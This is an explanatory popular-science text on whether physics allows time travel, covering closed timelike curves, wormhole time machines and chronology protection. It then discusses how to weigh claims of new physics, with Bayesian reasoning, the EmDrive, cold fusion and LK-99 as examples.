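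Hiscock's voyage to the centre of the Galaxy and back depends on the same effect. His ship speeds up for half of each leg and slows down for the other half. At its fastest, its clocks run about 15,000 times slower than the Earth's, so the trip takes 60,000 years on Earth but only about 40 on board. Even with a perfect engine, which turned all its fuel into light, the ship would have to shrink to about a 31,000th of its mass in each of the four burns. These ratios multiply, so a thousand-tonne ship would need nearly one and a half times the mass of Mars in fuel. Known physics therefore allows travel into the distant future, but it would take an absurd amount of fuel, and there would be no way back to the time the traveller left.

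### Paths that loop into the past

A closed timelike curve is a path through spacetime that returns a traveller to their own past. The traveller never moves faster than nearby light, and their watch always runs forwards. No such path exists in special relativity. General relativity can allow one because Einstein's equation relates the curvature at each place to the matter there but does not determine how the places connect. Visser (2002), in *The quantum physics of chronology protection*, writes that without some added principle the theory is "completely infested with time machines".

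The logician Kurt Gödel found a famous example in 1949. All the matter in his universe rotates together, which tilts the directions light can take so far that a closed timelike curve passes through every point. The matter is ordinary dust with positive energy, but a traveller would need a rocket moving at 71 per cent of the speed of light or more. Gödel's universe also differs from ours, which expands, appears to have a positive cosmological constant rather than a negative one, and shows no sign of rotating.

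A rotating cylinder shows how such a loop can arise. Willem van Stockum worked out the geometry of an infinitely long cylinder of spinning dust in 1937. For a circle of radius r around the axis, inside the dust and at a single moment of the time coordinate t, the separation between neighbouring points is

ds² = r²(1 − ω²r²/c²) dφ²

where ω is the rate of rotation and φ the angle around the axis. A positive ds² is a distance in space, while a negative one is an interval of time. If r is greater than c/ω, the whole circle is an interval of time, so a traveller who follows it ages along the way and still gets back to the moment of departure. In 1974 Frank Tipler pointed out that loops can also appear in the empty space outside. Lobo gives the condition as ωR greater than half the speed of light, where R is the cylinder's radius.

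A cylinder ten kilometres in radius would have to be more than twice as dense as an atomic nucleus to spin fast enough to allow time travel without flying apart. A wider one could be less dense, but this solution to Einstein's equations also requires the cylinder to be infinitely long.

In 1988 Morris and Thorne, working with Ulvi Yurtsever, found a way to use ordinary time dilation to turn a wormhole into a time machine. Suppose mouth A stays on Earth while a ship tows mouth B away and back at 0.8 of the speed of light, taking ten years by Earth's clocks. B's clock then reads six years. Seen through the tunnel, the two mouths have never moved apart, so their clocks still agree. If the tunnel is very short, someone who enters B when it returns in year 10 comes out of A in year 6, four years earlier.

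This machine could never take anyone back to before year 4. Light that leaves A in year 4 meets the returning mouth B when B's clock reads 4, so it comes out of A at the moment it left. Light that leaves any earlier reaches B when B's clock reads later than the time it left, so it comes out of A after it left.

Placing one mouth in strong gravity would have a similar effect. As Thorne (1992) explains in *Closed timelike curves*, almost any movement of the mouths, or any difference in gravity between them, eventually turns the wormhole into a time machine. The obstacles are the same as for any wormhole, which needs exotic matter and which nobody knows how to make.

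Physicists usually dismiss these solutions as "unphysical". Visser is uneasy that they need a different excuse for rejecting each one, and Thorne points out that physicists have a poor record of judging what is unphysical. From the 1930s to the 1950s, leading physicists held that the pressure of very dense matter could not exceed a third of its energy density. In the early 1960s, Yakov Zel'dovich used a simple model to show that it could. Physicists also used to call negative energy densities unphysical.

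### Hawking's conjecture

In *Chronology protection conjecture* (1992), the physicist Stephen Hawking proposed that the laws of physics prevent closed timelike curves from appearing. He proved part of this. If someone creates closed timelike curves in a limited region of an infinite space that had none before, and no singularity (a place where the curvature becomes infinite) forms, then the matter must break the weak energy condition somewhere. A finite version of Tipler's cylinder made of ordinary matter would therefore not work.

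Quantum fields can break that condition, so Hawking needed a further argument, about what happens just before the first loop closes. In the wormhole example, a flash of light that leaves A shortly before year 4 enters B, comes out of A and sets off again. Each lap takes a third as long as the one before, so the flash completes infinitely many laps before year 4. Its energy also triples on each lap because B is rushing towards it. The accumulated energy ought to destroy the machine.

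Ordinary light looping through a wormhole time machine need not build up without limit, because a wormhole mouth spreads light out like a diverging lens. If the mouths are far apart compared with their width, the light thins out faster than it gains energy. But quantum fields fluctuate even in empty space, and these fluctuations follow the same loops. In 1982, Hiscock and Deborah Konkowski found that the energy of the fluctuations grows without limit in a simpler spacetime with closed timelike curves. Thorne and his colleagues assumed that the spreading would prevent this in a wormhole, but in 1989 several groups, including his own, found that it does not. *Closed Timelike Curves, Singularities and Causality* (2021) compares this buildup to the howl of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker.

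Physicists then disagreed about whether the effect is strong enough. For a simple wormhole, Thorne estimates that it distorts spacetime by about

δ ≈ ℓ² / (D × cΔt)

Here D is the distance between the mouths, Δt is the time left before the first loop closes, and ℓ is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, at which physicists expect quantum effects of gravity to dominate. A distortion δ of about 1 would destroy the machine. The formula gives a δ above 1 if Δt is small enough, but it becomes unreliable when Δt is too small. Sung-Won Kim and Thorne first thought this happens when cΔt reaches the Planck length. With the mouths a metre apart, δ would by then be only about 10⁻³⁵, far too small to matter.

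Hawking objected that Δt and D depend on who measures them, but their product does not. The formula should therefore hold until D × cΔt falls to ℓ², when the distortion is 1. Thorne accepted the objection but saw a way around it. A circuit through two widely separated wormholes spreads the fluctuations further and weakens them. Visser, in *Traversable wormholes*, extended this idea to a ring of many wormholes, none of which is close to being a time machine on its own. The distortion in such a ring can stay arbitrarily small, however close the ring is to closing a loop.

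### Why the answer waits for quantum gravity

The best theorem on the subject does not depend on how strong the effect is. In *Quantum Field Theory on Spacetimes with a Compactly Generated Cauchy Horizon*, Kay, Radzikowski and Wald (1996) proved a result about any time machine made in a limited region without singularities. For a simple field that does not interact with itself, the boundary where time loops begin always contains points at which the field's energy is infinite or has no defined value. Other physicists had found special cases in which the energy stays finite on the way to the boundary, but the theorem shows that the calculation still fails at those points on the boundary itself.

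Visser describes two ways to read the theorem. If the theory of quantum fields on a smoothly curved spacetime were exact, a time machine could not form. Most physicists think this theory is only an approximation, in which case the theorem shows where it stops working. Near the boundary there are closed loops in space shorter than the Planck length. A wave that fits on such a loop has an energy of at least about 10²⁸ electronvolts, some 10¹⁵ times the energy of a proton collision at the LHC. Kay and colleagues see their result as support for Hawking but decline to guess whether a full quantum theory of gravity would avoid the problem.

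*Chronology Protection of Rotating Black Holes in a Viable Lorentz-Violating Gravity* (2025) still describes Hawking's chronology protection conjecture as unproven. General relativity predicts closed timelike curves deep inside rotating black holes, and *Quasi-bound States of Scalar field inside the Dyonic Kerr-Sen Black Hole* (2026) finds that waves in the corresponding region of one model keep growing. This supports the conjecture, although the paper only suggests that the growing waves would destabilise the region and does not calculate the effect.

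*Metric–affine gravity with dynamical chronology protection* (2026) proposes using a ban on time machines as a guide to finding a theory beyond general relativity. It argues that any theory forbidding closed timelike curves has to depart from general relativity, which has exact solutions containing them. Such a theory would still need independent evidence, because its ban on time machines is an assumption.

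Hawking also called the absence of "hordes of tourists from the future" strong experimental evidence against travel to the past. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because we should see no tourists if nobody has built a time machine yet. He notes in the paper that warping spacetime would not let anyone return to before the warping began, and the wormhole could take nobody back to before year 4.

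### Killing your grandfather

A time traveller who kills her grandfather before he has children is never born, so she cannot go back and kill him. The Russian physicist Igor Novikov proposed that only self-consistent histories happen. On this view, she could travel back, but something would always stop her from killing him.

Physicists have tested this idea on a simpler case that Joseph Polchinski suggested. A billiard ball goes into a wormhole, comes out earlier and knocks its younger self off course, so that it never goes in. In 1991 Fernando Echeverria, Gunnar Klinkhammer and Thorne found consistent outcomes, in which the older ball strikes only a glancing blow. The younger ball still goes in on a slightly different path, and that path makes the blow a glancing one. But the same starting conditions allow many consistent outcomes, and the laws of motion do not determine which one happens.

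Deutsch proposed a quantum rule in 1991, requiring the traveller to come out of the loop in the same quantum state as she went in:

ρ = Tr_A[U(ρ ⊗ ρ_A)U†]

Here ρ is her state, ρ_A is the state of whatever she meets, and U is their interaction. Tr_A then discards everything except her state. In quantum theory, at least one ρ always satisfies the rule.

To apply Deutsch's rule to the grandfather paradox, let p be the probability that the traveller exists. If she exists, she goes back and prevents her own birth by killing her grandfather. If she doesn't, he lives and she is born. So one trip round the loop turns p into 1 − p. Without quantum theory, p has to be 0 or 1, and neither works. The rule requires only that p = 1 − p, so p is a half. Deutsch, who believes that quantum theory describes many parallel worlds, takes this to mean that she leaves a world where her grandfather lived and arrives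 in one where she kills him.

The drawback is that the rule preserves her state but not its connections with anything outside the loop, so the person who comes out has memories that no longer match the events she remembers.

Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues (2010), in *Closed timelike curves via post-selection*, require the connections to survive as well. They start from quantum teleportation, which relies on a linked pair of particles, one held by the sender and one by the receiver. One time in four, the sender's measurement shows that the receiver's particle needed no correction, as if it had the teleported state before the sender measured. Nobody can exploit this, because the result is random. Lloyd and colleagues suppose that in a closed timelike curve this result occurs every time.

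Contradictory histories then have a probability of zero, and the probabilities of the others scale up so that they add up to one. If the traveller's gun normally misfires once in a million shots, it is now certain to misfire when firing would create a contradiction. *Time-Travel Paradox in a Bohmian Extension of Deutsch's Approach* (2026) builds a similar forced accident into Deutsch's model, for a particle that returns and blocks its own way. The accident is quantum tunnelling, in which a particle gets through a barrier that should stop it.

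The two models also disagree about what happens when a traveller copies a proof from a book and takes it back in time to the book's author, so that nobody ever thinks of the proof. Deutsch's model needs an extra rule to handle this case. In the other model, the loop produces a random mixture of all possible proofs. Either model would let a computer quickly solve every problem whose answers are quick to check. Lloyd and colleagues conclude in *The quantum mechanics of time travel through post-selected teleportation* (2010) that choosing between the two may require a theory of quantum gravity or experiments on a real closed timelike curve.

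### Time machines in the laboratory

Lloyd and colleagues ran an experiment with single photons at the University of Toronto. One property of each photon represented the traveller going forwards in time, and another represented the traveller going back. A rotating plate acted as the gun, and two further measurements recorded whether it had flipped the photon. Among the photons that came out as the theory requires, the measured probability that the gun had worked was 0.01 ± 0.04, consistent with zero.

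No photon went back in time in the experiment. The experimenters got the certainty that the theory predicts by ignoring every photon that came out differently, a method called post-selection. In the same way, someone who tosses a coin all day and writes down only the heads will have a record of nothing but heads. The experiment shows that ordinary quantum mechanics correctly describes the photons they kept, but it cannot show that the other outcomes would be ruled out in a real closed timelike curve. The experimenters report that nobody has ever seen evidence of such a curve.

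A 2014 simulation of Deutsch's model at the University of Queensland had a similar limit. A second photon stood in for the traveller's older self, and the experimenters had to work out the self-consistent state and prepare the photon in it. *Entangling Disciplines* (2025) implements Deutsch's solution to the grandfather paradox as a circuit for present quantum computers. Simulations of post-selected time loops also have a use in decoding scrambled quantum information. *Experimental simulation of postselected closed timelike curves for decoding scrambled quantum information* (2025) describes tests on IBM's machines, and *Closed Timelike Curve Decoding on Quantum Hardware* (2026) continues this work. All of these are quantum computing experiments.

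### The verdict on the past

Known physics allows travel to the future. Travel to the past through ordinary space would need new physics, as would a faster-than-light signal, because relativity holds there to high precision.

Nobody yet knows whether reshaping spacetime could let anyone reach the past. Warp drives and wormholes are also unproven, but a time machine looks less likely because it would need the same exotic matter and would also have to survive the formation of the first loop in time. Two warp bubbles or two Krasnikov tubes, suitably arranged, would make a time machine, but a single tube would not. If Hawking is right, a shortcut to another star might be possible and be destroyed only when someone tried to turn it into a time machine.

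## How should a claim to have seen new physics in a device be tested?

Warp drives and time machines exist only as equations, but other proposals start from a device that already seems to do something current theory does not allow. Either the theory or the measurement is wrong, and it can be hard at first to tell which.

### What a surprising result is worth

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, combines a new report with what physicists knew before:

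odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the report if the effect is real ÷ chance of the report if it isn't)

An engineer's report that a sealed box propels itself would contradict conservation of momentum, a law nobody has seen fail in three centuries of testing. A physicist might therefore put the odds that the law fails in this device at 1 to a million.

The engineer's measured thrust is twelve times the error bar. Random scatter alone would produce a result that far out less than once in 10³² attempts, but the error bar covers only the errors somebody thought of. Suppose one careful laboratory in ten would miss something else, such as a bracket that bends as it warms up. The chance of such a report is then about 0.1 if the thrust isn't real and at most 1 if it is. The report therefore improves the odds that the thrust is real at most tenfold, from 1:1,000,000 to 1:100,000.

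Even good laboratories make measurement errors. In September 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos sent from CERN had arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have, a difference six standard deviations from zero. The team later found a badly connected fibre-optic cable in its timing system.

If two more laboratories found the box's thrust using different equipment, the odds that the thrust is real would rise to 1 to 1,000. Results from copies of the first balance would add little, because the copies would probably share its flaw. If a laboratory with a 99 per cent chance of detecting a real thrust found nothing, the odds would fall about a hundredfold.

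The starting odds are a judgement. Someone who began at 1 to 1,000 would reach even odds after the three positive reports, but would still agree with the first physicist about how much each new experiment should change the odds.

In a 1953 lecture on what he called pathological science, the American chemist Irving Langmuir said that one warning sign is an effect that stays close to the limit of detection. If the thrust measured from a device is spurious, it tends to shrink on a better balance, which removes part of its cause, whereas a real thrust stays the same.

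### NASA's search for breakthroughs

Marc Millis led NASA's Breakthrough Propulsion Physics programme from 1996 to 2002 and had to decide which claims of this kind deserved funding. The programme looked for ways to travel without propellant, to travel faster than light, and to supply the energy for both. *Progress in Revolutionary Propulsion Physics* (Millis, 2011) explains how to choose research questions by comparing each goal with known physics and turning the main objections into topics for study. For example, a drive without propellant seems to break momentum conservation, so researchers should ask whether anything in the surrounding space could take up the momentum.

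Millis advises reviewers to judge how rigorous a proposal is, because judging whether an unfamiliar idea will work can take as much effort as researching it. It is a good sign if the proposers know which issue could prove their idea wrong, and a bad sign if they ignore contrary evidence or rely on a few samples. A reviewer who follows this advice can fund a careful test of an unlikely idea, since a null result is also useful, and still doubt a positive result.

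Researchers working with the programme found no thrust from an antenna whose inventors expected it to push itself along. They also found no sign that an electric potential changes how fast time passes for charged particles. After NASA ended the programme, Millis co-edited a book on the subject and summarised more than three dozen ideas from it in a table. Nine had been tested. He lists seven of those as errors, one as having data no better than chance, and one as inconclusive.

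One mistaken claim involved the "lifter", a light frame that rises when connected to a high voltage. Two separate investigations concluded that it rises by blowing charged air downwards. Another mistaken claim began in 1992, when the Russian engineer Eugene Podkletnov reported that a spinning superconductor partly shielded objects above it from gravity. A later team, with his help and instruments fifty times as sensitive as his, could not reproduce the effect.

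Millis listed an experiment by Martin Tajmar, a physicist now at TU Dresden, as an unresolved curiosity. Tajmar's gyroscopes had given odd signals near very cold spinning rings, as if the rings were dragging space around with them far more strongly than general relativity predicts. According to TU Dresden's *Breakthrough Propulsion Physics*, the signal fell below the noise once his group properly isolated the rings from vibration and heat.

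### The EmDrive

Roger Shawyer, a British engineer, proposed the EmDrive in the early 2000s. It is a closed copper cavity shaped like a cone with its tip cut off. An amplifier fills it with microwaves. Shawyer argued that the microwaves push harder on the wide end than on the narrow one, but they also push on the sloping side, and the forces on all the walls add up to zero. Millis compares such schemes to pushing on a car's dashboard from inside the car.

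A thrust would break energy conservation too. A force F on a device moving at speed v adds energy at a rate Fv. If the device produces k newtons for each watt, whatever its speed, it gains energy faster than the amplifier supplies it once

v > 1/k

With the thrust per watt that NASA engineers later reported, the EmDrive would be a perpetual motion machine above about 830 kilometres per second, because it would gain kinetic energy faster than it used electrical energy. A lamp shining backwards also produces thrust, but its thrust per watt is only 1/c, so it would have to travel faster than light to do the same.

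In 2016 White, March and colleagues at NASA's Johnson Space Center published a positive result in *Measurement of Impulsive Thrust from a Closed Radio Frequency Cavity in Vacuum*. They mounted a cavity 23 centimetres long on a torsion pendulum, an arm that swings slightly when pushed, and ran it in a vacuum at 40, 60 and 80 watts. They reported a thrust of 1.2 ± 0.1 millinewtons per kilowatt, twelve times the error bar. In one run at 60 watts, the arm moved less than four thousandths of a millimetre, which they interpreted as a force of 106 micronewtons, about the weight of half a grain of rice.

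White and colleagues knew that the amplifier's aluminium cooling block expanded as it warmed, which shifted the balance of the arm in the same direction as the supposed thrust and by slightly more. To separate the two effects, they assumed that thrust starts suddenly and heating builds up slowly. They fitted a line to the later, steady drift in the record, shifted it down to start at the moment they switched on the power, and counted the size of the shift as thrust. But the signal took about 20 seconds to reach its peak. They attributed this delay to the heavy load on the pendulum, but it made thrust harder to distinguish from heating.

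Tajmar's group began publishing tests of its own EmDrives in 2015. In Centauri Dreams' *Marc Millis on Mach Effect Thruster, EmDrive Tests* (2018), Millis summarizes the group's 2018 work, in which false thrusts appeared where there should have been little or none. The apparent thrust remained when the group cut the microwave power entering the cavity by a factor of 10,000. The likely cause was the Earth's magnetic field acting on the current in the power cables.

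The group then rebuilt the NASA arrangement. *In a comprehensive new test, the EmDrive fails to generate any thrust* (2021) reports that Tajmar traced the "thrust" to heat. As the engine warmed, it bent its fastenings and shifted the balance's zero point. His team could make a similar thrust appear or disappear by changing how the engine hung.

Tajmar, Oliver Neunzig and Marcel Weikert describe the final version in *High-Accuracy Thrust Measurements of the EMDrive and Elimination of False-Positive Effects* (2021). They hung the engine from a bearing to remove most of the thermal drift and ran it from an on-board battery so no power cables could disturb it. They found no thrust over a wide band of frequencies. Any force from the engine had to be smaller than the force from a beam of light of the same power.

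| Test | Thrust per kilowatt (millinewtons) |
|---|---|
| Chinese team, 2009 (figures from New Atlas) | 288 |
| White and colleagues, 2016 | 1.2 |
| Tajmar, Neunzig and Weikert, 2021 | None found; below about 0.003 |

The claimed effect shrank by a factor of about 100,000 as the controls improved. The Dresden work is stronger evidence than an ordinary null result because the group reproduced the false signal and showed what caused it.

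### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a simple electrical cell. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, using an electrode made of palladium, a metal that absorbs deuterium. They reported more heat than the electricity and chemical reactions could explain, along with neutrons and tritium, which fusion produces.

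Unlike the EmDrive, cold fusion would break no conservation law, since deuterium holds ample energy. The problem is the rate of fusion. Theorists calculated in 1989 that the two nuclei in a deuterium molecule would fuse about once in 10⁵⁶ years. Deuterium nuclei would have to fuse more than 10⁵⁰ times faster than that to produce a watt in a few cubic centimetres of palladium.

The reaction products did not fit either. About half of ordinary deuterium fusions release a neutron, so a watt of heat would come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to give somebody standing a metre away a lethal dose within an hour. Fleischmann and Pons reported far fewer. Supporters had to suppose that the nuclei fused into ordinary helium instead and passed all the energy to the metal without radiation. For the claim to be true, fusion therefore had to be enormously faster than expected and also end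 in a new way. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment failed, and in November 1989 a US government panel advised against special funding.

Google began funding a re-examination of cold fusion in 2015. Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) reports that about 30 researchers at several institutions spent $10 million and published their results in *Nature*. They found no evidence of cold fusion, but their three lines of work are not equally strong evidence against it.

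The strongest null result concerned claims that nickel powder heated with hydrogen gives out over 10 per cent more energy than it takes in. The team built calorimeters, which measure heat, that could detect an excess of that size, and found none in 420 samples. A second group bombarded palladium with deuterium for weeks and saw no extra tritium. The third line of work was less conclusive because the experiments seldom reached the conditions under test. Some supporters say that fusion starts only when palladium holds more than 0.875 deuterium atoms per metal atom, and the team passed that level just twice in several dozen attempts.

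The search led to more productive work on firing deuterium ions into metal, which is known to cause fusion. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) describes an experiment by Curtis Berlinguette, who helped lead the Google search. His team used a cell much like the 1989 one to push extra deuterium into the target, and the fusion rate rose by 15 per cent. The apparatus produced less than a ten-billionth of the energy it used.

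In July 2026, two other veterans of the search and their colleagues reported a stranger result. In *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2026) fired deuterium ions at palladium and titanium foils and counted the protons that fusion releases. The fusion rate fell as they lowered the collision energy, as expected, but stopped falling below about 2,000 electronvolts. At 250 electronvolts it was more than 10¹⁸ times the rate for bare nuclei.

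At the weakest points the detector recorded only about one proton every ten hours, against one background count every six days. Because the expected rate drops so steeply, a few ions with too much energy could also create a false plateau, but Karahadian and colleagues measured the spread of energies and judged it too small to do this. The plateau appeared in both metals, which makes an error less likely.

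Some independent support also comes from Konrad Czerski of the University of Szczecin in Poland, who says in Physics World's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* that his group found a similar plateau more than two years earlier with a different technique. The two groups' palladium results agree well, but their titanium results differ. The groups also disagree about the cause, though neither explanation needs a new particle or force. Berkeley Lab's *When it comes to fusion materials matter* (2026) suggests that electrons and defects in the metal partly shield the nuclei from each other's repulsion, while Czerski thinks deuterium in the metal is fusing at ordinary thermal energies.

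These experiments do not show that the 1989 claim of cold fusion was right. With the ion beam off, the counts fell to the background level, and even the slowest collisions had about 10,000 times the energy of atoms at room temperature. But the experiments do suggest that a metal can strongly affect how nuclei fuse inside it, which was part of what Fleischmann and Pons believed.

### A surprise that survived

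Physicists had good reason to doubt Bednorz and Müller's ceramic superconductor too. The record temperature for superconductivity had been about 23 degrees above absolute zero since 1973, and the pair reported signs of it starting at around 35. They called their 1986 paper "Possible High Tc Superconductivity" because they had measured only a sharp fall in electrical resistance, which can have other causes.

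A superconductor also pushes out magnetic fields, unlike an ordinary good conductor. Bednorz and Müller soon found that their ceramic did this, and a group in Tokyo confirmed both this and the loss of resistance before the end of the year. The recipe used ordinary laboratory chemicals and a furnace, so other groups could make their own samples. As they improved the recipe, the samples superconducted at higher and higher temperatures.

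The starting odds were also much better than for the EmDrive. The ceiling theorists had expected came from one theory of how superconductors work, not from a conservation law. Even a sceptic who began at odds of 1 to 100 would have reached 10 to 1 in favour after three independent confirmations, if each multiplied the odds by ten. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize in 1987, the year after their paper.

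The same checks can also refute a claim quickly. In July 2023 a South Korean team announced that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature, and laboratories around the world began making it within days. By mid-August researchers had traced its sudden fall in resistance to an impurity, copper sulphide, which changes structure at about 104 °C.
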